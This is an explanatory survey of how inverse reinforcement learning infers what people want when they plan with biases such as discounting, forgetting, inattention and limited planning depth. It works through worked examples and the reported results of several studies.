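Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the café. With $k = 1$ and a seven-step detour, the café must be worth between 20 and 30 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she could have taken the short road past the doughnut shop without stopping there.

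If Beth passed a closed noodle shop on her way to the café, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and carried on. If she was almost sure the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she wouldn't have walked there. If she knew it was closed, we can't infer from her route whether she likes noodles. The posterior therefore links what she wants to what she believed.

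In a third example, the same person eats twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café, which they reach by Beth's detour. Counting visits suggests that they prefer doughnuts, and so does a model without changes of mind, which has to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because a detour around temptation is hard to explain for someone who simply likes doughnuts. That probability is not much better than even, and it rises when the researchers give high noise a lower prior probability.

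Slides on the same work by Evans and colleagues give an example of procrastination. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, then puts it off for the remaining seven days. Doing the work has a one-time utility of −1, and helping is worth $R$ for each day left afterward. A perfect planner who starts the day after promising gets $R$ six times, so they do the work if $R$ is more than about 1/6. A naive planner with $k = 1$ makes the promise if $R$ is above 0.41, but then keeps postponing the work if $R$ is below 1. Waiting a day halves the felt burden of the work from 1 to ½ and gives up only one day's benefit, which feels like $R/2$. So this person could care several times as much about helping as an unbiased person who left the work undone. In Evans and colleagues' simulation, the inferred value of helping was low whether or not the model included discounting, but it was higher when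 the model did.

### What agreement with human judges shows

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's. The 120 judges in the first experiment favoured temptation as an explanation, but they also considered others, such as wanting variety and enjoying a long walk.

In the second experiment, judges saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 for a route like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. The researchers sorted most of these into four types that the model could represent. For both routes, the judges and the model agreed on which type was least likely. Both also favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because it explains the routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, as they do in Alice's table.

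In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut trips and the café trip, and 27 of them (54%) thought the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 0.59, but 27 is only two more than half. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each person answered once, the 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result doesn't establish that most people would agree with the model. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because 54% is the share of people who chose the café, however sure each of them was, while 0.59 is the probability the model assigned to that preference.

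Agreement with human judges is good evidence that the model captures how people explain one another's behaviour, including their shared normative assumptions, but much weaker evidence that the inferred wants are correct. Alice and Beth are drawings on a map, so the researchers could not check the inferences against a real person's preferences. If people tend to see temptation where there is only a change of mood, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues chose a simple, familiar setting because they expected people to judge it well, and they list finding alternatives to human judgement as a priority for further work.

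### The same steps for other biases

An observer can replace discounting with almost any error they can simulate. The slides by Evans and colleagues include a hiker who chooses a spectacular peak despite a small risk of disaster. An observer who assumes that the hiker weighed the risk exactly must conclude that the hiker considers the view worth the risk. But the hiker may have judged the risk by imagining only a few outings. If the risk is 1%, someone who imagines ten outings will picture no disaster about 90% of the time.

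*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) simulates people whose decisions combine fast, automatic reactions with slower deliberation. Standard IRL could infer the wrong goals for them and suggest help that left them worse off, whereas a version that included both systems inferred the right goals.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models forgetting by simulating a person in a T-shaped maze who has to look at an object in one room, then walk to the matching object at the end of one of the arms. At each step, the person has some chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. Simulated people with perfect memory look once and then go. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they look for longer. With a 70% chance, they go back to check, and with no memory, they guess without looking.

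The observer sees only the person's movements and surroundings. It keeps many guesses about the forgetting rate and, for each one, many guesses about what the person currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that made that move likely. In one run with a true rate of 40%, it did not clearly favor 40% or 60% at first, because both can produce the same moves. After 100 steps, its average error across all rates was less than 1 percentage point.

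Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and more often told very forgetful people which way to go. An assistant that treated every wrong turn as random would have no reason to choose between these kinds of help. However, the observer was given the form of the forgetting and the person's goal of reaching the matching object, so it had to infer only the rate of forgetting and the person's current memories.

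### Drivers who overlook things

Banerjee and colleagues also take the wants as known and infer only the bias, in this case a tendency to notice or overlook certain objects. Their simulated driver settles on a construal $C$ at the start of a trip, with probabilities that depend on the bias weights $\lambda$. The observer can't see the construal, so the likelihood of a trip is an average over all of them:

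$$P(\text{trip} \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose keeping a patch of ice in mind is worth 2 points to a driver. Suppose also that drivers who notice the ice cross it 5% of the time, and those who don't cross it 90% of the time. If the driver crosses it on 67 trips out of 100, they must be noticing it on about 27% of trips. The log-odds of noticing are then −1, and since these equal $2 + \lambda$, the bias $\lambda$ is −3.

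Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five on each of 25 small road layouts. The researchers then chose the three weights that made each driver's trips most likely. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights, but those for parked cars were often far off.

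The difference arises because a driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone but 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. If noticing a parked car is worth 80 points, a driver with a weight of −50 still has log-odds of 30 in favour of noticing it, and so is practically certain to do so. A driver with a weight of +50 behaves in the same way, so an observer can't tell from their trips which weight they have. To measure this bias, the observer would need roads on which parked cars matter less.

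Standard IRL failed to reproduce the driving of someone who overlooked ice, probably because a bonus for ice changes what the driver wants but not what they expect. The inattentive driver plans as if the road were dry, so they treat two icy gaps between cones as equally good. The driver in the IRL model likes ice but still expects to slip 40% of the time, and takes that risk into account when planning around the cones. Banerjee and colleagues allowed only a few extra rewards. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, a separate reward for every position and action could fit the trips much better, but those rewards would be useless on another road.

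The researchers also used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset in which a car had to merge, give way or change lanes. They used a driving program already trained to drive well as the perfect planner, and simulated inattention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. The three biases concerned the visible vehicle's position relative to the driver's direction of travel, its heading, and whether it was getting closer. The method reliably recovered the weights for 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

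Banerjee and colleagues took the surrounding traffic from a real dataset but had to simulate the inattentive drivers' actions, because the dataset records where vehicles went but not what their drivers did. The simulated drivers followed the same model that the inference assumed, including choosing what to notice only once per trip. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a bias when the model is right. The researchers say that testing the method on human behaviour is an important next step, as is inferring rewards and attention together.

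An observer can make that joint inference easier by asking people to focus on particular things. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first shows a robot how to do a task in their own way, then gives more demonstrations while concentrating on features that the robot names. The inference uses one reward function for both sets of demonstrations but a separate noise parameter for each feature in each set. It treats the person in the second set as careful about the named features and careless about the rest. For example, someone who held a cup over a laptop the first time, but keeps the cup away from the laptop when asked to think about it, probably cared about the laptop all along.

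### Beliefs behind a comparison

The same approach works when the observed behaviour is a choice between two video clips, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual models assume that people compare the rewards earned in each clip, or how good each action would be if the machine acted perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge actions by what they believe the machine can do. For clips 1 and 2,

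$$\ln \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = \beta \Big[ \sum_{\text{clip 1}} \gamma^t A_{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \gamma^t A_{\text{belief}}(s_t,a_t) \Big]$$

Here $A_{\text{belief}}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the machine's usual behaviour in state $s$, if the machine then acts as the person imagines it would.

Suppose people choose between two clips, one of a car starting along a short road beside a cliff and the other of it taking a safe road worth 0. Arriving by the cliff road is worth $w$ and falling off is worth $-w$. People choose the cliff clip 40% of the time, so with $\beta = 1$ the cliff road seems to be worth $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$ to them. An observer who assumes that they expect the car to arrive safely concludes that $w = -0.4$, which would mean they don't want the car to arrive. If people instead give the car a 30% chance of arriving,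 then $0.3w - 0.7w = -0.4$, so $w = 1$.

Wrong beliefs can also make the trained machine worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated labellers judging clips of a machine on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. Some machines made a fixed share of their moves at random. The table shows the average reward each machine earned after training.

| Random moves the labeller expects | Machine makes 0% | Machine makes 10% | Machine makes 30% | Machine makes 50% |
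|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For three of the four machines, the best result came from labellers who had correct beliefs about the machine's ability. For the slightly clumsy machine, labellers who expected it to perform perfectly did better than those who knew it was clumsy.

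Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to test whether real people's beliefs matter. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched the car drift and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Attention checks and balancing left 46 people in each group. Those who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

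Judging by people's written comments, the crash video also lowered their opinion of the car's skills, which supports Dandekar and colleagues' explanation. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety for a while. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the video changed what people believed or what they wanted, so the experiment is better evidence that the video affected choices than that it did so only through beliefs.

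An observer may be able to infer what people want without knowing all their beliefs in advance. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same goal but choose different clips of it because they disagree about how its surroundings work. The model scores each clip by adding the rewards in it to how promising its last position seems to the person. The second part of the score can account for disagreements about what will happen next, and the inference recovered the same rewards from both people. The researchers still had to know where in the calculation the false beliefs belonged.

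### The observer has to know which bias to look for

A planner has no standard place for a bias. In *What are biases anyway*, Armstrong describes building many toy agents with preferences and biases and finding none of them very universal, because people use the word "bias" for mathematically different things. For example, present bias changes the weight on future rewards, while forgetting changes the person's record of the past. An observer therefore needs to know which kind of bias is at work to know which part of the planner to make adjustable.

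Fitting the data well also isn't enough to choose a model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that many models of a person's beliefs can represent the same feedback and the same goals. One of them works only because it already contains the goals the observer is trying to infer.

The observer also can't infer an explanation that its model leaves out. Evans and colleagues' simulated people can be tempted, mistaken or noisy, but they can't get bored of the café and want a change, which was one of the explanations offered to the human judges. Boredom has a probability of zero however many trips the observer watches, so the model has to attribute a choice made out of boredom to temptation, a false belief or noise.

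If people use separate heuristics for separate kinds of task, the observer needs a new list of possible biases for each. Even within driving, Banerjee and colleagues needed two lists. One covered ice, cones and parked cars for their small road layouts, and the other covered the positions and movements of other vehicles for the Waymo scenes.

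## Can the planner be learned, and can it differ between situations?

A list of possible biases for every kind of task would be long, and it would still miss some. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether the planner could be learned from behaviour instead. They took the behaviour of simulated people in thousands of small tasks and used a neural network to infer both how these people planned and what they wanted.

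Behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how they plan. Even if we assume that they plan the same way in similar tasks, they could still want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst way to get it. Shah and colleagues therefore added a further assumption. One version of their method assumes that the person plans almost perfectly, and another assumes that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

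Experimenters can sometimes arrange to know exactly what someone wants. Filan (2020), who interviewed Shah for a podcast, suggested paying people in lottery tickets. A second 100 dollars may be worth less to someone than the first, but two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. This holds only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging odds is one of the biases the observer is looking for.

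### A neural network as the planner

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network* to turn a task and a reward function into a policy, as any planner must. Its layers imitate the rounds of the Bellman calculation. On a grid, the value of a move depends only on nearby squares, so one layer can value every move from every square and the next can keep the highest value for each square. The network performs these two steps ten times. Training sets the numbers used in each round, so the network can also learn a biased version of the calculation, such as one that overestimates how likely moves are to succeed.

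Training consists of many small adjustments that bring the network's policy closer to the observed one. It can adjust the network alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

*Algorithm 1* first trains the network to predict what the person does in the tasks with known rewards, after which the network should reflect the person's biases. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network reproduces the person's behaviour there too.

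*Algorithm 2* works without known rewards. It trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, uses that network to make a first estimate of what the person wants, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Nothing in this joint adjustment keeps the network close to perfect planning. The hope is that small adjustments from a perfect start will reach a slightly biased planner before they reach an absurd one. Filan pointed out that how strongly the method assumes near-perfect planning then depends on details such as the length of training, and suggested a penalty for moving away from perfect planning. Shah agreed that this might be better, and said that the perfect start was the first approach that came to mind.

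The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and a move could slip sideways. Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators made no random errors: a perfect planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident planner. The other six were noisy versions of these.

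Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest, while Algorithm 2 received no rewards but could simulate perfect planning on another 7,000 grids. Each demonstration was a complete policy, showing what the person would do in every square, which is far more than anyone could observe of a real person. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

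### What learning the planner gained and lost

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a perfect or a noisily rational planner and then froze it, which amounts to assuming a planner. They also replaced the network with an almost exact calculation of perfect planning. The averages for the two groups of six come from the paper's individual results.

| Planner used in the inference | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
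|---|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect planning assumed | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, noisy rationality assumed | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, Algorithm 1 | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, Algorithm 2 | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation of perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but the network was a poor substitute for an exact calculation. For the perfect demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2. (The 86.2% appears to belong to a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as adjusting them together, and the appendix gives 88.5% for that version.) Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

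The average over all twelve demonstrators seems to show the opposite, with Algorithm 1 well ahead of the exact planner. That is because the exact planner modelled someone who makes no random errors, so it earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was a noisy version of the perfect planner. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten every method in the table, but the experiment didn't include one.

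Learning the biases themselves also had little clear benefit. Among the demonstrators without noise, the network that assumed perfect planning did as well as the two that learned the planner, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals it, whatever detours they take, so the grids were a mild test of bias.

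The noisy hyperbolic discounters are better evidence. Algorithm 1 earned 98.5% and 98.8% of the possible reward for the naive and sophisticated versions, while the network that assumed noisy rationality earned 77.3% and 74.5%. Algorithm 2 did about as badly as that network, at 75.8% and 77.0%. So learning this bias improved the results when the observer knew some of the rewards, but starting from a nearly perfect planner was not enough. In most other cases the known rewards helped less than Shah had expected.

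### Good predictions from worthless rewards

As described earlier, the version of Algorithm 2 that started from an untrained network predicted actions well after Shah and colleagues moved the walls, but recovered almost none of the reward. The exact planner shows the same mismatch in reverse. These are the results for the perfect demonstrator:

| Planner used in the inference | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the possible reward earned |
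|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, perfect planning assumed | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 2 from an untrained network | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The best and worst planners at predicting the demonstrator's moves swapped places when ranked by how well they inferred rewards. Prediction accuracy may have been low partly because several moves are often equally good, so a planner can choose differently from the demonstrator and lose nothing. With five possible actions, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

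The untrained version predicted best for all twelve demonstrators and earned exactly 2.6% for each. The identical scores suggest that a perfect planner given its rewards would have behaved the same way whoever the demonstrator was. Shah called such a pair of planner and rewards "nonsense" and noted that a random reward function would also earn about zero on these grids.

With real people, an observer could measure only the middle column of this table. Anyone who picked a method by how well it predicts would pick the last row.

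They concluded that observers need something between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. The smallest step is to learn a single number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) estimates the noise parameter from data, separately for each kind of feedback, because demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two options. This improved the inferred rewards even for people with strong systematic biases. A single noise parameter can't correct a consistent mistake, as the snack and meal example showed, but it can stop the observer from treating every action as deliberate. Banerjee and colleagues go a little further, with three attention weights per driver. With so few numbers to adjust, the observer is much less likely to learn a nonsensical planner, but it will still attribute any bias those numbers can't express to something else.

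### A fixed horizon for drivers

Another compromise keeps a familiar planner but changes how far ahead it considers alternatives. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, did this for the route model mentioned at the start. Their simulated driver weighs all possible paths, with some noise, for the next $H$ road segments, then follows the single best route to the destination. The driver is a perfect planner when $H = 0$, is noisily rational when $H = 1$, and follows the maximum-entropy model when $H$ has no limit.

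In tests on nine cities, $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many paths nearby and rely on approximations beyond that. But the gain in accuracy was tiny. The model predicted the whole route correctly for 50.3% of car trips, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method, and for 55.6% of moped and scooter trips, compared with 55.5%. The result for $H = 10$ also doesn't mean that drivers are short-sighted, because the simulated driver always knows the best way to the destination.

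A more flexible reward function made a much bigger difference. With the same planner, accuracy for cars rose from 45.5% to 50.3% when the reward function changed from a weighted sum of road features to a neural network plus a separate number for each road segment. Those extra numbers can compensate for errors that have nothing to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward.

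That is a sensible fix for a navigation app, which only has to suggest the right road. But it misdescribes the drivers, since presumably none of them chose that road because they valued the gate. A planning bias that affected the same road every day would also be learned as part of the rewards. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect people's real preferences. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the app may have done some of the planning in the data.

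The model also has separate rewards for each region, and these predict routes less well in other regions. Barnes and colleagues take this as evidence of local preferences. The difference could also come from local planning habits, which the model can only represent in the rewards because it uses the same planner everywhere.

### A planning depth that changes from moment to moment

A single planning horizon can't describe someone who looks far ahead on an empty road but only a step ahead when a car is coming. Kim and colleagues' method, SC-AIRL, lets planning depth vary with the situation. It builds on *adversarial IRL*, which trains a reward function and a policy against each other. Training adjusts the reward function to score the person's actions above the policy's, and adjusts the policy to raise its own score. Ideally, this continues until the policy's actions look like the person's.

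SC-AIRL does this for each participant with one reward function and four policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything later, much like the mixture of planning and habit that Keramati and colleagues proposed. While the reward function is being trained, all four policies count equally. The method then freezes the reward function and the policies, and fits a *router*, a small network that gives each planning depth $h$ a probability in each situation $s$. The predicted behaviour is the mixture

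$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Suppose that when a pedestrian is halfway across a road, the shallowest policy waits 80% of the time and the deepest waits 30% of the time. If the router assigns a probability of 70% to the shallowest policy and 30% to the deepest, the predicted chance of waiting is 65%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the vehicle's colour. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane motorway until they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every car, and they scored points more quickly at higher speeds. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the crossing and between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds for the motorway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched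 the person's, in road layouts or traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Model | Crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, unlimited planning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL, mixture changes with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying the actions, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |
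| A rule based on time to collision, with no reward function | 0.485 | 0.794 |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement over the standard method came from using a single limited planning depth. For drivers, about half came from letting the mixture of depths change with the situation, which fits the evidence that people adjust how far ahead they plan.

But both models without a reward function beat SC-AIRL on the motorway, and one of them is a simple rule based on how soon a collision would happen. Drivers do nothing at most moments, so the two models' identical scores may mean that both mostly predicted inaction. Inferring a reward function was a disadvantage for prediction in these games, but the reason to infer one is to learn what people want.

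SC-AIRL adds less on that question than its accuracy suggests. The method freezes the reward function before fitting the router, so letting the planning depth vary with the situation improves the predictions but doesn't change the inferred wants. The limited planning depths could have changed the wants earlier in training, but the effect seems to have been modest. The rewards from SC-AIRL and the standard method correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the motorway, compared with about 0.80 and 0.87 between two training runs of SC-AIRL itself.

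This agreement is reassuring if the standard method was roughly right about what people wanted, but both methods could share the same mistake. During training, SC-AIRL's policies also received a penalty for collisions and, in the crossing game, a bonus for arriving, so Kim and colleagues supplied part of the goal themselves instead of inferring all of it from behaviour. They describe the inferred rewards as a summary of each participant within one game, not as the person's true rewards, and they don't use them to predict behaviour where the rules of movement differ.

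Kim and colleagues checked whether the inferred depths reflect something real about people. Participants with higher anxiety scores had less variable depths in the crossing game (a correlation of −0.30), but the link weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for how well people had played. More impulsive drivers shifted their depth more when they came up behind another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, estimates of this shift from different training runs on the same drivers were only weakly consistent, with reliabilities between 0.17 and 0.28. They propose a better test, which would put the same person under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth falls.

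### Routines as short programs

If people often follow rules of thumb, an observer could try to infer the rules directly. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then going. Their method, ROTE, shows a language model a record of someone's movements and has it write about 30 short computer programs that might explain them. It then weights each program by how well it fits:

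$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{record}) \propto P(\text{program}) \prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \text{program})$$

Here $o_t$ is what the person sees at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what they do. Each program names one action at every step. Suppose that action gets a probability of 90% and the five others share the remaining 10% equally. A program that matches 18 of 20 moves is then about 91,000 times as likely to produce the record as one that matches 15, so a few moves are usually enough to pick out the best programs.

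To compare ROTE with people, Jha and colleagues asked ten participants to act out ten routines in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks. Another 25 people saw about 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these human predictors, even though they had seen three extra recordings first.

ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L-shape. People did much better when the player was moving all the pink blocks to a corner or patrolling the grid clockwise. Moving the blocks has an obvious purpose, but patrolling is also a repetitive routine, so the results don't divide neatly into habits and goals.

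ROTE also beat a method that infers people's beliefs and goals. Over a longer stretch of about ten moves, ROTE predicted roughly 30% of people's actions correctly, and the goal-based method predicted 16%. Guessing among the six possible actions would be right 17% of the time. Because the goal-based method did no better than guessing, ROTE's advantage over it is weak evidence that goals don't matter.

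Jha and colleagues say that their work only predicts actions and does not infer beliefs or goals. A program of this kind is a policy, and it need not contain a reward function. Someone might walk around the edge of a grid because they enjoy it, because they are being paid, or because they have lost something there. The same program describes their behavior in all three cases, but in the third it no longer fits once the person finds what they lost and stops walking.

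The programs did carry over to new grids. After watching a scripted player in one grid, ROTE predicted the same player's moves in a different grid better than the other methods did. This would help an observer infer wants most if the program had a replaceable goal. "Take the shortest path to a green block and pick it up" splits naturally into a planner (take the shortest path) and a want (green blocks), so the observer could use the same planner for someone who wants blue blocks. "Turn right at every wall" can't be split this way, so the observer would have to know why the person adopted that routine to learn anything from it about what they want.

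### What each extra heuristic costs

Each extra way a person might plan gives the observer another way to explain their choices without referring to what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies people who want the same things but discount the future at different, unknown rates. More reward functions fit their behaviour than would if the observer knew the rates. Because of this ambiguity, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the answer as a set of pairs of reward function and planning horizon that reproduce the behaviour.

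For example, suppose two people each choose between a reward of 1 now and the same reward of $x$ after three steps. One waits and the other doesn't. If the observer knows that their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, then $x$ must be between $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$ and $1/0.7^3 \approx 2.92$. If the discount factors could be anything between 0 and 1, any $x$ above 1 fits. Watching a hundred more people wouldn't narrow this range, because each has their own unknown discount factor.

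Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms for finding a shared reward function and individual discount factors that reproduce everyone's behaviour. These may not be the correct ones, since in this example $x = 1.5$ and $x = 15$ would both reproduce the behaviour.

A shared prior can recover much of what is lost through the extra freedom. Suppose the observer knows that people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and sees 75% of them wait. Those who wait must have discount factors above 0.7, so $x$ is about 2.92. But the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If discount factors were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the same 75% would imply that $x$ is about 1.63.

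The same reasoning applies to one person who switches between heuristics. Suppose someone chooses between a near and a far option, and the observer initially thinks they are equally likely to prefer either. The person sometimes picks the option they prefer and sometimes follows a rule such as "take the nearest" or "take the farthest", regardless of their preference.

| How often the person follows a rule | Chance they prefer the far option if they take the near one | Chance they prefer the far option if they take it |
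|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% |
| "Nearest" 20% of the time | 17% | 100% |
| "Nearest" 20%, "farthest" 20% | 20% | 80% |
| "Nearest" 45%, "farthest" 45% | 45% | 55% |

With one rule in the model, taking the far option still proves that the person wanted it. With a second rule, it no longer does, and if the person follows the rules most of the time, their choice is almost no evidence of what they want. A model with more rules fits more behaviour but supports weaker conclusions about what people want.

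How weak depends on how often people follow each rule, which an observer can estimate from choices where the person's wants are already known. As future work, Shah and colleagues proposed a more general version, in which a system would learn a prior over planners from many tasks. This prior would allow for different heuristics in different tasks but stop the observer from inventing a new one whenever convenient.

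The estimate takes a fair amount of data even in this simple case. Suppose the only rule is "take the nearest", and the observer watches 50 choices in which the person is known to prefer the far option. If the person takes the near one in 10 of them, they seem to follow the rule 20% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 17% in the table could be anything from 8% to 24%. All 50 choices would also need to come from the same kind of task, because someone who rarely picks the nearest cinema may nearly always pick the nearest sandwich shop.

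## How much does a wrong model of the person matter?

Even after seeing 50 of someone's choices, an observer knows only roughly how often that person follows a rule of thumb, and a model of a real person will be wrong in other ways too. Some wrong models lead to conclusions that are worse than a guess, while others barely affect the conclusions.

### What biased behaviour reveals

Chan and colleagues tested whether biased people's rewards are harder to infer than rational people's when the observer knows exactly how each person plans. They simulated people in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw up to 30 of each person's actions and calculated the exact probability of every candidate.

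Every type of departure from perfect planning except loss aversion had at least one setting that, given enough data, led the observer to give the true reward function more probability than perfect planning did. The exception makes sense because a loss-averse person in these simulations plans perfectly for a distorted reward. The true reward was easiest to infer from strongly optimistic people, then from people who treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then from noisily rational people. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

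A bias can make it easier to infer what someone wants. In one simulation, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are going more slowly than the driver would like. An observer tries to infer which of four possible levels of concern for speed the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at all four levels, so the observer learns almost nothing from the merge. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but overtakes by going off the road if they care enough. The observer can learn from this mistake because it depends on what the driver wants.

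| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to the right answer | Share of the possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 44% | 98.1% |
| 7 | 25% | 85.6% |

The probabilities are converted from average logarithmic scores, and guessing would give 25%. We would expect these values if the three-step driver overtakes for two of the four answers and the five-step driver for one. The last column shows how well a car would do by acting on a single best estimate, which comes from a different method. This column varies much less, so a poor estimate of what the driver wants can still be good enough for this one manoeuvre.

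Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner always takes the better of two options, however small the difference. A noisily rational person makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how large it is.

### Treating a biased person as noisily rational

These benefits disappear if the observer assumes the wrong planner. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased people as noisily rational with $\beta = 10$, the inference became much worse, and sometimes worse than no inference. An observer who has seen no behaviour gives each of the 64 candidates a probability of 1.6%, but one who misreads behaviour can become confident in a wrong candidate and give the true one far less. The logarithmic score heavily penalises this error, so a very bad score doesn't always mean that a machine acting on the inference would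 perform badly.

In one example, a simulated person on a small grid looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the bottom one of two rewards, and goes to it. A noisily rational person would do this only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational therefore concludes that the person values the two about equally, although the person never considered the top one.

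Using a rough model of a person's bias often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. The model could have the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or confuse two types of short-sightedness, limited planning depth and steep discounting. But an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. These results come from simulated people who each had a single, unchanging bias.

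*AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that nearly rational models of people can be very inaccurate. In a building game, the near-optimal models it trained predicted real people's actions very poorly and finished the structures much faster than people did. Among models trained to imitate people, one that used earlier moves predicted better than one that used only the current state, perhaps because earlier moves indicate how skilled each player is.

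### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model of a person can ruin the inference about what that person wants. Improving the model may therefore be of limited use if small errors remain.

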